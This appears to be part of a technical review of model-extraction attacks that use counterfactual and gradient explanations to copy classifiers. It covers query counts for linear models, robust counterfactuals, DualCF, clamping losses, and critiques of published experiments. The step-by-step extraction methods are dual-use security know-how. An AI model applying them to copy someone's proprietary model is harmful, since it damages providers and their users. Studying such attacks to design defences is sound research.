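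The result also fails when some features are frozen, a case Otto and colleagues leave open. Under Euclidean distance, however, the number of counterfactuals needed is easy to work out. If $k$ features can't change, one counterfactual gives the relative weights of all the others. That leaves the $k$ frozen weights and the threshold unknown. Each counterfactual gives one equation in these unknowns, so $k+1$ counterfactuals are enough if the frozen features vary suitably between queries. For example, if the lender treats income as fixed, the counterfactual for the applicant at (40, 30) is (40, 10), and the one for another applicant at (46, 30) is (46, 18). An extra 6 of income offsets an extra 8 of debt, so the weights are again in the ratio 4 to −3.

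### Distances with corners

Now let the distance be the largest change in any one feature. The shortest way from (3, 0) to the boundary is to lower $x_1$ and raise $x_2$ by the same amount, which gives the counterfactual (2, 1). The direction of the change, (−1, 1), shows only that the two weights have opposite signs, since it would be the same for $5x_1 - x_2$ or $x_1 - 9x_2$. The ball of unchanged decisions is a square with (2, 1) at one corner, and many different lines pass through that corner without entering the square.

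Otto and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with another query. They send (−1, 1), which is a "no", and get back (1, −1). Both counterfactuals lie on the boundary, so

$$2a_1 + a_2 = b, \qquad a_1 - a_2 = b.$$

Setting $b = 1$ and adding the equations gives $a_1 = 2/3$, and then $a_2 = -1/3$. This is the original line divided by three. (The printed solution is $\tfrac13(2,1)$, without the minus sign. It can't be right, because it makes the left side of the first equation 5/3 instead of 1.)

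For non-differentiable norms, they show that $p+1$ counterfactuals are enough. The attacker uses one query to learn the direction $v$ in which the service moves its inputs. For a linear model, this direction can be the same for every query, except that it reverses on the other side of the boundary. The attacker then sends $p$ more linearly independent queries, one of which is $v$, and solves the resulting equations. Without such care, a query can return a counterfactual the attacker already has. For example, (4, −1) lies on the same diagonal as (3, 0) and gets the same counterfactual, (2, 1). If the early queries land on the boundary, the method may need up to $2p-1$ counterfactuals.

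These are upper bounds, and an attacker who keeps the first answer can do slightly better. The attacker needs $p$ points on the boundary that together determine it. The first query supplies one, and the attacker can choose the other $p-1$ queries so that their offsets from the first, together with $v$, span all $p$ dimensions. This is why two queries were enough in the two-dimensional example. This method uses only the positions of the counterfactuals, so it also works for an attacker who doesn't know the distance function.

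A provider can therefore make a linear model harder to copy through its choice of distance. With 20 features, the attacker needs about 20 counterfactuals instead of one, which is still a tenth of the number of labels needed. The measure that Wachter and colleagues recommended, which divides each absolute change by the feature's typical deviation, also has corners, so its answers usually change a single feature. From such an answer, the attacker learns which feature has the largest product of absolute weight and typical deviation, the sign of that weight, and the distance to the boundary along that feature, but almost nothing about the other 19.

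### What follows from queries nobody chose

These counts all apply to an attacker who picks the queries. Applicants who pool their results can't pick them, and may have too few answers to find the boundary. But they can often still deduce what the model would decide for someone new.

If the attacker has only labels, they still know that any input between two refused ones must also be refused, because the model's boundary is linear. Otto and colleagues show that the attacker can be certain about a larger region. If an approved input, a refused input and a new input lie on a straight line in that order, the new one must be refused. If it were approved, the refused input would lie between two approved ones, which a linear boundary doesn't allow. In the running example, (3, 0) is a "yes" and (−1, 1) is a "no", so (−5, 2), which is the same distance further along the line, must be a "no".

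The full "No" region consists of all inputs $x$ that can be written as

$$x = \sum_{i \in \text{No}} u_i\, x^{(i)} - \sum_{i \in \text{Yes}} u_i\, x^{(i)}, \qquad \sum_{i \in \text{No}} u_i - \sum_{i \in \text{Yes}} u_i = 1, \qquad u_i \ge 0.$$

For (−5, 2), the coefficients are 2 for the refused input and 1 for the approved one. If the approved inputs and all the points between them were lamps, the "No" region would consist of the refused inputs, all the points between them, and the shadows this group casts. Swapping the roles gives the "Yes" region. Checking whether a new input belongs to either region is a linear programming problem, which standard software solves quickly even with many features.

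Each counterfactual enlarges both regions by adding a boundary point and a ball. Under Euclidean distance, one counterfactual and one label settle the label of every input. Under the largest-change distance, the counterfactual (2, 1) for the query (3, 0) proves that every input with $x_1 > 2$ and $x_2 < 1$ is a "yes" and that every input with $x_1 < 2$ and $x_2 > 1$ is a "no". This settles two of the four quarters of the plane, but the settled share falls steeply as the number of features grows. With 20 features, one counterfactual settles two of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) such sectors around it.

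The deductions are certain only if the model is linear. If it isn't, a pool of applicants could wrongly conclude that the bank will approve someone.

### Counterfactuals that overshoot the boundary

Providers have good reason not to return a point exactly on the boundary, because an applicant who follows the advice but ends up a few pounds short would get a second refusal. A robust counterfactual avoids this because every input within a stated radius $\rho$ of it also gets the new label. With Euclidean distance and a radius of 1, the robust counterfactual for the query (3, 0) is (0.91, 1.05), which is one unit beyond the boundary.

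An attacker who knows the radius can undo the shift by stepping back one unit along the same line, to (1.8, 0.6). For differentiable norms, Otto and colleagues count one robust counterfactual and one label, which they call a "factual query". For non-differentiable norms, they count $p+1$ of each. They conclude that robust counterfactuals add a layer of privacy because of these additional labels.

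Withholding the labels seems to add little protection. The boundary always lies between the query and its robust counterfactual, so the attacker knows which way to move from the counterfactual to reach it without asking for the label. Otto and colleagues' formula for the threshold uses the label to decide whether to add or subtract the radius, but for a "yes" query it gives the right line only if the attacker also reverses the gradient so that it points to the "yes" side. With a non-differentiable norm, the robust counterfactuals of queries from one side all lie on a single plane parallel to the boundary. About $p$ of them determine that plane, the known radius gives the distance to shift it, and one label is enough to tell the two sides apart. Most services would return the labels with the explanations.

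Hiding the radius doesn't help much if the service is two-sided. Counterfactuals from opposite sides of a linear boundary overshoot it by the same amount, so the midpoint between them lies on the boundary. Another example from Otto and colleagues, which uses the largest change as the distance and a diamond-shaped safety margin, shows this. The robust counterfactual of (3, 0) is (4/3, 5/3), and that of (−1, 1) is (5/3, −5/3). The midpoint is (1.5, 0), and $2 \times 1.5 - 0 = 3$. (The printed example swaps the labels of the two queries and the signs in its two equations, though the line it arrives at is correct.)

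*DualCF* had already used the midpoint in 2022, for overshoot that arises in a different way. Many generators keep searching until the model is confident in the new label, for example until its probability reaches 90 percent. In a logistic model, this happens at a fixed distance beyond the boundary. The attacker sends $x$, gets the counterfactual $w$, sends $w$ as a new query, and gets its counterfactual $w'$. If $x_0$ is the point where the line through $x$ crosses the boundary at a right angle, then

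$$w = x_0 + \alpha\, a, \qquad w' = x_0 - \alpha\, a,$$

where $\alpha$ depends on the required confidence. The average of $w$ and $w'$ is $x_0$, and the difference between them has the direction of $a$. Two calls thus give a copy that agrees with the model on every input. In the running example with a 90 percent requirement (taking $2x_1 - x_2 - 3$ as the log-odds of "yes"), $w$ is (0.92, 1.04), $w'$ is (2.68, 0.16), and their midpoint is (1.8, 0.6), the same boundary point as before.

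The lemma fails if the two overshoots are unequal. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose probability of repaying is at least 70 percent, and its explanation service aims for 90 percent in one direction and 10 percent in the other. The midpoint then lies where the probability is 50 percent, well on the refused side of the true boundary. A search that stops as soon as the answer is good enough also overshoots by a different amount each time. If the direction is still right, the attacker can correct the threshold by searching the segment between $w$ and $w'$, which takes about ten labels. If the service is one-sided and does not explain $w$, the attacker can search from $x$ to $w$ instead. Both the lemma and this correction require a straight boundary. *DualCF* leaves extending the lemma to nonlinear models as an open problem and instead trains a surrogate on the pairs.

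### Gradients as explanations

Some services explain a decision by showing how strongly the model's score responds to each feature. The simplest version is the gradient of the score, which for an image classifier can be displayed as a saliency map that highlights influential pixels. A linear model $a^\top x$ has gradient $a$ at every input, so one gradient reveals all the weights, as Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*. For a logistic model with score $f(x)$, the attacker recovers the weights by dividing the gradient by $f(x)(1-f(x))$.

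For a linear model, a gradient and a score together reveal slightly more than a Euclidean counterfactual, because they also fix the common scale of the weights and therefore the probabilities. The counterfactual reveals only the model's decisions, but those are all that fidelity measures. The difference is larger for nonlinear models, where a gradient describes the model near the query and a closest counterfactual describes the boundary, however far away. If the query is far from the boundary, its gradient may reveal little about where the decision changes.

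Gradients can nevertheless recover some networks completely. Milli and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer of $h$ ReLU neurons,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i^\top x,\, 0),$$

where $A_i$ contains the incoming weights of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is its outgoing weight. The gradient at $x$ is the sum of $w_i A_i$ over the neurons that are switched on. It stays constant as $x$ moves, until a neuron switches. The attacker draws a random line through the input space and uses halving to find two very close points with different gradients. Most likely only one neuron switches between them, so the difference between the gradients is that neuron's $w_i A_i$, up to its sign. Repeating this $h$ times gives every neuron, and a set of $2h$ linear equations settles the signs.

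The procedure takes on the order of $h \log h$ gradient queries, regardless of the number of input features $d$. A query that returns only the value of $f$ supplies one number, and the network has $dh + h$ parameters, so at least on the order of $dh$ such queries are needed. (Oksuz and colleagues' review calls these label queries, but in the theorem they return the numerical output. Bare labels would give even less information.) The proof assumes that the vectors $A_i$ are linearly independent, which is impossible if there are more hidden neurons than inputs. For example, the proof does not cover a network with 23 inputs and 50 hidden neurons.

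Milli and colleagues also trained surrogates to match the target's gradients as well as its outputs, measuring accuracy rather than fidelity. On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, one gradient query reproduced a one-layer network that would otherwise take 784 queries. A convolutional network took 10 gradient queries to reach 95 percent accuracy, compared with 1,000 ordinary ones. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the same kind of network took 100 instead of 10,000, but for two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only tenfold. Gradients gave a larger advantage when the attacker had no real images and sent random noise. Ten gradient queries then gave 84 percent accuracy on the digits, while 10,000 ordinary queries gave 71 percent. Smoothing the gradients, as some saliency methods do for clearer maps, made practically no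 difference to the attacker.

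## Training a copy on queries and their counterfactuals

A neural network's decision boundary bends, so an attacker can't solve for it from one or two counterfactuals as they can for a linear model. Aïvodji and colleagues instead treated each counterfactual as another labelled example and trained an ordinary network on everything the service returned. This simpler method works with any classifier and any counterfactual generator.

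### Building the training set

The attacker first draws $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, using whatever they know about the target's data. They send each input to the prediction interface, which returns its label $m(x_i)$, either 0 or 1, and to the explanation interface, which returns a counterfactual $w_i$. The counterfactual must have the other label, so the attacker now has the training set

$$T = \{(x_i,\, m(x_i))\} \cup \{(w_i,\, 1 - m(x_i))\}.$$

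In the lender example, the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 30 adds two rows to $T$: the query (40, 30) with the label "refuse", and its counterfactual (49.6, 22.8) with the label "approve". $T$ doesn't record which rows were queries or which counterfactual belongs to which query, so the training makes no explicit use of the perpendicular direction between a query and its counterfactual.

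The attacker then chooses the surrogate's weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(x,y)\in T}\Big[y \log s_\theta(x) + (1-y)\log\big(1-s_\theta(x)\big)\Big] + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert_1,$$

where $s_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the surrogate gives to label 1. The sum is the usual cross-entropy loss, which is large when the surrogate is confident and wrong. The last term pushes weights towards zero to prevent overfitting.

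Aïvodji and colleagues describe the training set as balanced by construction. Suppose the target labels 190 of 1,000 people as high earners and the other 810 as low earners. Each person's counterfactual has the opposite label, so $T$ contains 190 + 810 = 1,000 examples of each class. Without the counterfactuals, the surrogate would be trained on only 190 high earners and might learn little about them.

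A training set of queries and their counterfactuals has equal numbers of each class when the service has two classes and returns one counterfactual for every query, whichever class it predicts. If a lender gives counterfactuals only for refusals and refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants, the attacker gets 300 refused examples and 1,000 approved ones (700 applicants and 300 counterfactuals).

No query in this attack depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can send all of them in one batch or divide them among several accounts. The method also suits applicants who pool the letters they received from a bank, since it doesn't require anyone to choose the inputs.

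### The experiments and their results

The experiments used three public datasets: Adult Income, with 48,842 people from the 1994 US census; COMPAS, with 7,214 offenders in Florida; and Default Credit, with 29,986 credit-card users in Taiwan. About two-thirds of each dataset was used to train the target, and the rest was split equally between a test set and a pool of inputs for the attacker. The targets were small ReLU networks, with test accuracies of 84.7, 66.3 and 80.7 percent, respectively. The DiCE generator produced the counterfactuals.

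For each budget of 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 queries, the researchers drew ten random sets of inputs and averaged the fidelity of the resulting surrogates on the test set. The ranges below cover four settings, which varied by whether the attacker knew the architecture and whether the explanation service used the training data.

| Dataset and source of the inputs | 100 queries | 250 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries |
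|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income, real records | 89.0–89.4% | 91.8–92.4% | 92.2–93.6% | 94.2–94.9% |
| Adult Income, each feature drawn separately | 86.2–86.5% | 89.1–90.0% | 91.7–92.1% | 92.6–93.5% |
| Adult Income, uniform | 81.6–82.3% | 82.6–84.3% | 83.7–85.8% | 83.7–85.8% |
| COMPAS, real records | 87.1–89.1% | 89.6–91.3% | 92.0–92.9% | 92.4–93.9% |
| Default Credit, real records | 96.9–97.2% | 97.5–98.0% | 97.8–98.4% | 98.0–98.6% |

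Drawing each feature separately works almost as well as using real records. On the census data, it takes about 1,000 queries to match the result of 500 real records. Uniform inputs do much worse, by about nine points at 1,000 queries. The counterfactuals of impossible people may lie on parts of the boundary that no real person is near. The test set contains only real people, so learning those parts does little to improve the surrogate's test results.

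A copying error may explain why the uniform results also seem to stop improving after 500 queries. In two of the four settings, the fidelity and accuracy printed for 1,000 queries match those printed for 500 to the second decimal. Averages over ten different draws would rarely match so closely. The Default Credit results contain two similar repetitions.

The ten repetitions behind the COMPAS averages are also not fully independent. The attacker's pool had only 1,192 records, so any two draws of 1,000 share most of their inputs.

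### Knowing the architecture

Aïvodji and colleagues found that attackers who didn't know the target's architecture did as well as those who did, and sometimes slightly better. They conclude that this knowledge gives no significant advantage, but their test made it easy to do without. All five of the attacker's candidate models were fully connected ReLU networks, and one had the same layer sizes as the target, differing only in its training settings.

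Keeping only the most faithful of the five surrogates could also inflate the score. The researchers describe measuring fidelity only on the test set, so they may have selected the surrogate on the same records they used to evaluate it. A real attacker would have to use some queries to make that choice.

*DualCF* provides some further support for the conclusion. It found little difference in fidelity on five datasets when the surrogate's last hidden layer had 50% fewer or 50% more neurons, or when the surrogate had an extra layer. These tests also covered only modest changes to small ReLU networks. Neither study tried to copy a decision tree with a neural network, or the other way round.

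Whether the service used its training data to generate counterfactuals made little difference either. With several counterfactuals per query, Aïvodji and colleagues noticed a small advantage for the attacker when the service used this data, but only up to 500 queries.

### Several counterfactuals per query

DiCE can return a set of $k$ counterfactuals for an input $x_0$. It looks for the set that minimises

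$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} L\big(m(c_i), y\big) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} |c_i - x_0| - \lambda_2\,\mathrm{diversity}(c_1,\dots,c_k),$$

where $L$ penalises counterfactuals that miss the desired label $y$. A larger $\lambda_1$ keeps the counterfactuals closer to the person's own data, and a larger $\lambda_2$ keeps them further apart from each other.

On the census data, Aïvodji and colleagues compared sets of three, five and seven counterfactuals, and fidelity rose with set size. They then fixed the size at five and the budget at 1,000 queries, and varied the weights $\lambda_1$ from 0.5 to 3 and $\lambda_2$ from 1 to 3. Higher weights tended to produce more faithful surrogates. This makes sense because a closer counterfactual locates the boundary more precisely, and a more diverse set covers more of it. Closeness and diversity also make the explanations more useful to applicants,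 who want small changes and a choice between them.

Larger sets also contain more labelled points, which complicates the first comparison. 1,000 queries yield 8,000 points with seven counterfactuals per query, but only 2,000 with one. The experiment shows that an attacker gains from larger sets if the service charges per query. It doesn't show whether five counterfactuals for one person help the attacker more than one counterfactual for each of five people.

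Larger sets also upset the balance between classes. If the target labels 19 percent of people as high earners and returns five counterfactuals for each person, about 71 percent of the training set are high earners. Fidelity still rose, so the attack doesn't need exact balance.

### A baseline that may have learned nothing

To show what counterfactuals add, Aïvodji and colleagues also trained surrogates on labels alone, using the attacker's whole pool. On the census data, this baseline used 8,059 labels and reached a fidelity of 81.3 percent. The counterfactual attack reached 84 to 86 percent with 1,000 uniformly drawn queries. Aïvodji and colleagues therefore claim that an attacker who doesn't know the data distribution can copy the model more faithfully than one who knows it fully and has eight times as many labels but no counterfactuals. Oksuz and colleagues repeat the claim in their 2026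 review.

The baseline's accuracy gives a reason to doubt this comparison. On the census data, it was 76.06 percent. The University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset* reports that 76.07 percent of the people in the full dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a model that always predicted this class would be almost exactly as accurate. The same is true of Default Credit, where the baseline's accuracy was 77.86 percent. OpenML's *dataset_default_of_credit_card_clients* (2024) lists 23,364 of 30,000 clients in the larger class, or 77.88 percent (the experiments used 14 fewer records).

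These matches suggest that the baseline learned to give nearly everyone the same label, though a model that makes real distinctions could have the same accuracy by coincidence. The matches are also closer than a purely random test set would normally produce, because class shares in samples of this size typically vary by about half a point. Keeping the class shares fixed when splitting the data would explain this. That is common practice, but the researchers don't mention doing it.

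On both datasets, the baseline has the same fidelity and accuracy whether or not the surrogate had the target's architecture, which fits the same explanation. Two different networks would rarely have scores that match to the second decimal unless both made constant predictions, although the researchers may have printed one result twice.

The fidelities are plausible too. If the census baseline labels everyone a low earner, its fidelity of 81.28 percent means the target labels 18.72 percent of people as high earners. Together with the target's accuracy, this implies that the target identifies 57 percent of the true high earners and is right about 73 percent of the people it labels as high earners. For Default Credit, the corresponding figures are 32 and 62 percent. Classifiers trained on lopsided data often miss many members of the rarer class.

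A properly trained baseline should also have done better than 76 percent. The University of Toronto lists the results of 16 standard algorithms on the census data, and the least accurate gets 78.6 percent. Another, 1R, uses a single feature and gets 80.5 percent. Those algorithms had more training records, but they had to learn from people's actual incomes, which no rule predicts perfectly, while the baseline only had to learn the target's own rule. The researchers published their code, so rerunning the baseline and counting how often it gives each label would settle the question.

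If the baseline is constant, its fidelity of 81.3 percent requires no labels, and "eight times as many labels" doesn't measure the value of a counterfactual. The attack with uniform inputs beats a constant model, but only by 2.5 to 4.5 points. At 100 queries, the difference is one point or less.

The results with real records are much more convincing. On the census data, a constant model would disagree with the target on about 18.7 percent of people, while the surrogate from the attack with 1,000 real records disagrees on about 5 to 6 percent. On Default Credit, 100 queries reduce the disagreement from 11.5 to about 3 percent. These surrogates clearly learned a good deal about their targets, though an attacker might have learned the same from labels alone.

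The two COMPAS baselines had different architectures. One had a fidelity of 71.4 percent and an accuracy of 61.1 percent, and the other had 85.0 and 65.0. At least one of them must give different predictions for different inputs, because two constant models would have either the same accuracy or accuracies that add up to 100 percent. The better baseline used 1,192 labels, and the counterfactual attack beat it by three to four points with only 100 queries. This is the best evidence in the experiments that counterfactuals save queries. But the baselines were trained on the same inputs and still differed by almost 14 points in fidelity. This suggests that how they were trained mattered a lot, and better training might have closed some of the gap between the better baseline and the attack.

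### Fairer comparisons with labels alone

Elsewhere in their review, Oksuz and colleagues explain how to measure what an explanation contributes. The right comparison is with the same attacker, minus the explanations:

$$\Delta = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q).$$

Here $M$ is the measure of success, such as fidelity, $A$ the attack, $o$ the prediction, $e$ the explanation, $K$ what the attacker already knows and $Q$ the query budget. The comparison with eight times as many labels changes both $K$ and $Q$. Both changes favour the baseline, so the result would have been more impressive if the baseline had learned properly. The 2020 experiments include no label-only surrogates at 100 to 1,000 queries, so $\Delta$ can't be calculated from their results.

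*DualCF* comes closer to a fair comparison, because it gives both kinds of attacker the same number of queries, surrogate architecture and training settings, and averages 100 runs for each number of queries. One label-only attacker chose inputs at random, and another used CoreSet, which picks inputs far apart from each other to avoid near-duplicates. Training on queries and counterfactuals beat both, by the widest margin when queries were scarce. This result is weaker than the 2020 claim, which implies that even thousands of extra labels can't make up for missing counterfactuals. The comparison still favours counterfactuals, because an attacker who receives them gets two labelled points per query instead of one.

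Some of the benefit may come from balancing the classes. When *DualCF* drew the queries from credit records with five good borrowers for every bad one, the label-only attacks became more variable, while the attacks with counterfactuals stayed more stable. But an attacker can also correct an imbalance without explanations, by giving the rarer class more weight in training or discarding some of the common one. If the target labels 18.7 percent of the census pool as high earners, the 8,059 labels include about 1,500 high earners, enough for a balanced training set of 3,000.

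Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, found a similar problem with attacks that use two other kinds of explanation, LIME and SHAP. Both show how much each feature contributed to a decision, and LIME also divides each feature's range into bins. They tested the components of an earlier attack, Autolycus, which uses these explanations to decide what to query next. Across six datasets, using reported importance to choose which features to change worked no better overall than choosing at random. LIME's bin edges raised fidelity by up to 41 points, but by default they are quartiles of the data supplied to LIME, so an attacker with similar data can calculate nearly the same edges and raise fidelity by about as much.

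Counterfactuals can't be replaced so easily, because their location depends on the target's boundary, which the attacker can't learn from their own data. Finding 1,000 boundary points by repeated halving would take around 10,000 label queries, so counterfactuals probably do save queries. Measuring the saving would require an experiment with a label-only attacker who both balances the classes and searches for the boundary. Neither the 2020 experiments nor *DualCF* includes such an attacker.

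Counterfactuals have also helped to copy models that detect security threats. *Adversarial XAI methods in Cybersecurity* (2023), the IEEE Signal Processing Society's announcement of a talk by Aditya Kuppa and Nhien-An Le-Khac, calls explanations critical to the adoption of such models. Kuppa and Le-Khac used counterfactuals to add examples from the different classes to the attacker's data, and combined this with distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. Oksuz and colleagues report that the combination beat both prediction-only extraction and distillation without counterfactuals, on targets that included neural networks and gradient-boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees). The comparison with distillation alone helps show what the counterfactuals added. But Kuppa and Le-Khac measured the copies' accuracy, so their results show how well the copies detect threats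 but not how often they make the same mistakes as the target.

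## Correcting the shifted boundary of the copy

A counterfactual lies close to the target's decision boundary, while the query it explains can lie anywhere. Ordinary training treats both as plain labelled points, so it tends to put the surrogate's boundary between them instead of beside the counterfactual. Researchers call this error "boundary shift". It is worst when queries are few or the service is one-sided. An attacker can correct it by collecting a second counterfactual for each query or by changing the loss function.

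### Boundary shift with one feature

Suppose a lender scores applicants on a single feature between 0 and 1 and approves everyone at 0.50 or above. An attacker sends the input 0, gets a refusal, and receives the counterfactual 0.52, which is slightly past the boundary. The attacker then fits a logistic surrogate, whose approval probability for an input $x$ is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w(x-t)}},$$

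where $t$ is the surrogate's boundary and $w$ is how steeply the probability rises there. The cross-entropy loss on the two points is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-wt}\right) + \log\left(1+e^{-w(0.52-t)}\right).$$

For any positive $w$, this is smallest when the boundary is equally far from both points, at $t = 0.26$. The surrogate labels both of its training points correctly, but it approves everyone between 0.26 and 0.50, whom the target refuses, so it misclassifies 24 percent of uniformly drawn inputs.

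More queries reduce the error. A refused query at 0.40 would also get the counterfactual 0.52, and the boundary of a steep surrogate would then move to 0.46, halfway between the two. A few random queries will usually include one near the boundary when there is only one feature, but with 20 features the boundary is a large surface, and most of it may have no query nearby.

Two-sided counterfactuals help too. An approved query at 1 would get a counterfactual at about 0.48, and any surrogate that separates 0.48 from 0.52 has almost exactly the right boundary. But on a curved boundary with many features, the counterfactuals of approved and refused people can lie on different parts of the surface, so some shift can remain. A one-sided service never supplies the points at 0.48. Its counterfactuals are all labelled "approve" and shift the surrogate's boundary towards the refused applicants. Dissanayake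 and Dutta saw this effect in home-equity loan data, where surrogates trained in the ordinary way gave scores above 0.5 to many inputs that the target put in the unfavourable class.

### The counterfactual of the counterfactual

The method in *DualCF*, by Wang, Qian and Miao, replaces the distant query with a point near the boundary. For each starting input $x$, the attacker

1. sends $x$ to the explanation service and receives its counterfactual $c$,
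2. sends $c$ as a new query and receives its counterfactual $c'$, which has the same label as $x$,
3. adds $c$ and $c'$ to the training set with their labels, and leaves $x$ out.

The attacker then trains a surrogate on all the pairs. A variant, DualCFX, keeps $x$ as well. In the one-feature example, $c$ is 0.52 and $c'$ is 0.48, so the surrogate's boundary goes to 0.50. (For a linear target, such a pair gives the exact boundary without any training.)

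A theorem from a different setting shows why close pairs help. In *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) consider pairs of training points that lie on opposite sides of the target's boundary, at most $\alpha$ apart. The theorem assumes that the surrogate matches the target on both points of every pair, so both models' boundaries cross the segment between them. It also assumes that every point on either boundary is within $\varepsilon$ of one of these crossings. Under these assumptions, no point on either boundary is more than $\alpha + \varepsilon$ from the other boundary.

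With one feature, the boundary is a single point and $\varepsilon$ is zero. The query and its counterfactual are 0.52 apart, so the theorem bounds the error at 0.52, and the actual shift of 0.24 is well within that. The DualCF pair is 0.04 apart, so a surrogate that classifies both points correctly is off by at most 0.04, however it was trained.

The two points of a pair should also stay together during training. Networks usually adjust their weights after each small batch of points, 32 in these experiments. If a batch contains 0.52 without 0.48, the surrogate can reduce its loss by moving its boundary down, away from 0.52. If the batch contains both and the boundary is already at 0.50, their effects on its position cancel, and the adjustment only makes the surrogate steeper. *DualCF* reports that fidelity fell when the points were shuffled so that pairs were separated.

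### Why stricter counterfactuals stay near the boundary

Many services keep searching until the model is confident in the new label. If this moved the counterfactual for the query at 0 out to 1, ordinary training would put the boundary at 0.50 and there would be no shift to correct. *DualCF* argues that this rarely happens because of the model's overconfidence. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as a network becomes more certain of its correct answers, so training continues to push the predicted probabilities for the training examples towards 0 or 1. This makes the probability rise more sharply at the boundary.

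For a logistic target with steepness $w$, the probability reaches 90 percent at a distance of $\ln 9 / w$, or about $2.2/w$, beyond the boundary. The counterfactual of 0 would be 0.61 at a steepness of 20 and 0.52 at a steepness of 110. A service with a very steep model can therefore require high confidence and still return a point close to the boundary.

The researchers varied the required probability from 0.6 to 0.9 and found little difference in DualCF's fidelity. They take this as support for their argument, but DualCF would be fairly insensitive to the threshold anyway, because the midpoint between $c$ and $c'$ stays the same if both move outwards by the same distance. Repeating the test with ordinary training would have been more informative, because a higher threshold should reduce the shift there if raising the threshold moves the counterfactuals.

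### What the DualCF experiments compared

The experiments used five datasets. In the two synthetic ones, points were spread evenly over a square, and a straight line or an S-shaped curve divided them into classes. The others were *Give Me Some Credit*, home-equity loans, and Boston house prices, where the task was to predict whether a price is above the median. Half of each dataset trained the target, a quarter supplied the attacker's queries, and a quarter was the reference set. The researchers averaged 100 runs for each number of queries.

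DualCF and DualCFX had the highest fidelity on all five datasets when there were few queries. Their results also generally varied less between runs, presumably because the training points end up near the boundary wherever the starting inputs are. DualCFX did slightly better than DualCF, and the researchers recommend it as the default.

It is harder to tell how many calls this performance requires. The plots show fidelity against the "size of queries", and the algorithm calls the explanation service twice for each of its $N$ queries. *DualCF* never says that the plotted number includes the second call, so that number most likely counts only starting inputs. If a service returns the label and the counterfactual together, DualCF at 50 on the axis has made 100 calls and should be compared with ordinary training at 100. Counting calls can shrink or reverse DualCFX's lead, as the earlier comparison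 on home-equity data showed.

To test the effect of boundary shift, it is fairer to compare ordinary training with DualCF than with DualCFX. DualCF and ordinary training both get two labelled points from each starting input, so DualCF's advantage must come from where its points lie. DualCFX gets three, so some of its advantage may come from the extra data.

The choice of distance mattered only on the real datasets. With few queries on those datasets, Euclidean counterfactuals gave more faithful surrogates than counterfactuals that minimise the sum of absolute changes, whether or not that sum was weighted by typical deviation. (The formulas printed for the Euclidean distance and the unweighted sum are swapped, but the discussion is consistent with the names.) The researchers suggest that sparse counterfactuals work poorly for inputs with many features. This agrees with the linear case, where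 a counterfactual that changes only one feature gives little information about the weights of the others.

### Clamping the surrogate at the counterfactuals

DualCF needs the service to explain an approval, and a one-sided lender won't do that. Dissanayake and Dutta leave the queries alone and change the training. Their Counterfactual Clamping Attack marks each counterfactual with a special label of 0.5, to distinguish it from ordinary inputs labelled 0 or 1. If $s$ is the surrogate's probability of approval, the loss for one training point is

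$$L_k(s,y) = \begin{cases} L(s,y) & \text{for an ordinary input,} \\ L(s,k) - h(k) & \text{for a counterfactual with } s \le k, \\ 0 & \text{for a counterfactual with } s > k, \end{cases}$$

where $L(s,y)$ is the cross-entropy loss from the previous section and $h(k) = L(k,k)$ is the lowest value that $L(s,k)$ can take.

Ordinary inputs keep the usual loss. For a counterfactual, a penalty applies only if the surrogate's probability $s$ is below $k$, which is normally 0.5. Subtracting $h(k)$ makes the penalty zero at $s = k$, which avoids a jump there. Setting $k = 1$ gives ordinary training.

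The clamping loss penalizes the surrogate less than ordinary training does. If the surrogate gives a counterfactual a probability of 0.1, the ordinary loss is 2.30 and the clamping loss is 0.51. At 0.5, the ordinary loss is still 0.69, so moving the surrogate's boundary further away from the counterfactual can reduce it. The clamping loss is already zero at 0.5 or above, so moving the boundary further doesn't reduce it.

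In the one-feature example, the refused query at 0 pushes the surrogate's boundary up. The counterfactual at 0.52 doesn't push back until the boundary has passed it, so for a reasonably steep surrogate the loss is lowest at about 0.52. The error falls from 24 percent to 2, and the attacker has used only the counterfactual of a refusal. (The push from such a distant query becomes very weak, so training may stop before the boundary gets there.)

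Approved queries also affect the result. The table shows where a steep surrogate would put its boundary given one refused query, one approved query, and the refused query's counterfactual, 0.52. DualCF also uses 0.48. The figures in brackets are the shares of uniform inputs that the surrogate gets wrong.

| Method | Refused at 0, approved at 0.8 | Refused at 0.3, approved at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.40 (10%) | 0.65 (15%) |
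| Ordinary training | 0.26 (24%) | 0.41 (9%) |
| Clamping | 0.40 (10%) | 0.52 (2%) |
| DualCF | 0.50 (0%) | 0.50 (0%) |

Clamping stops the boundary from passing the counterfactual but doesn't pull the boundary up to that point. In the first column, the two queries alone put the boundary at 0.40, and adding the counterfactual with clamping has no effect. Clamping is still better there than ordinary training, which does worse with the counterfactual than without it. In the second column, the approved query is further from the true boundary than the refused one, and adding the counterfactual with clamping prevents most of the resulting error.

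A simpler loss would train the surrogate to give every counterfactual a probability of 0.5. This would put the boundary at 0.52 in both columns. But if a counterfactual overshot to 0.70, the simpler loss would move the boundary to 0.70, while clamping would let it stay lower. Dissanayake and Dutta tested the simpler loss over 20 runs and found that it did worse than clamping. They suggest this is because it penalises counterfactuals deep inside the favourable region, like the one at 0.70.

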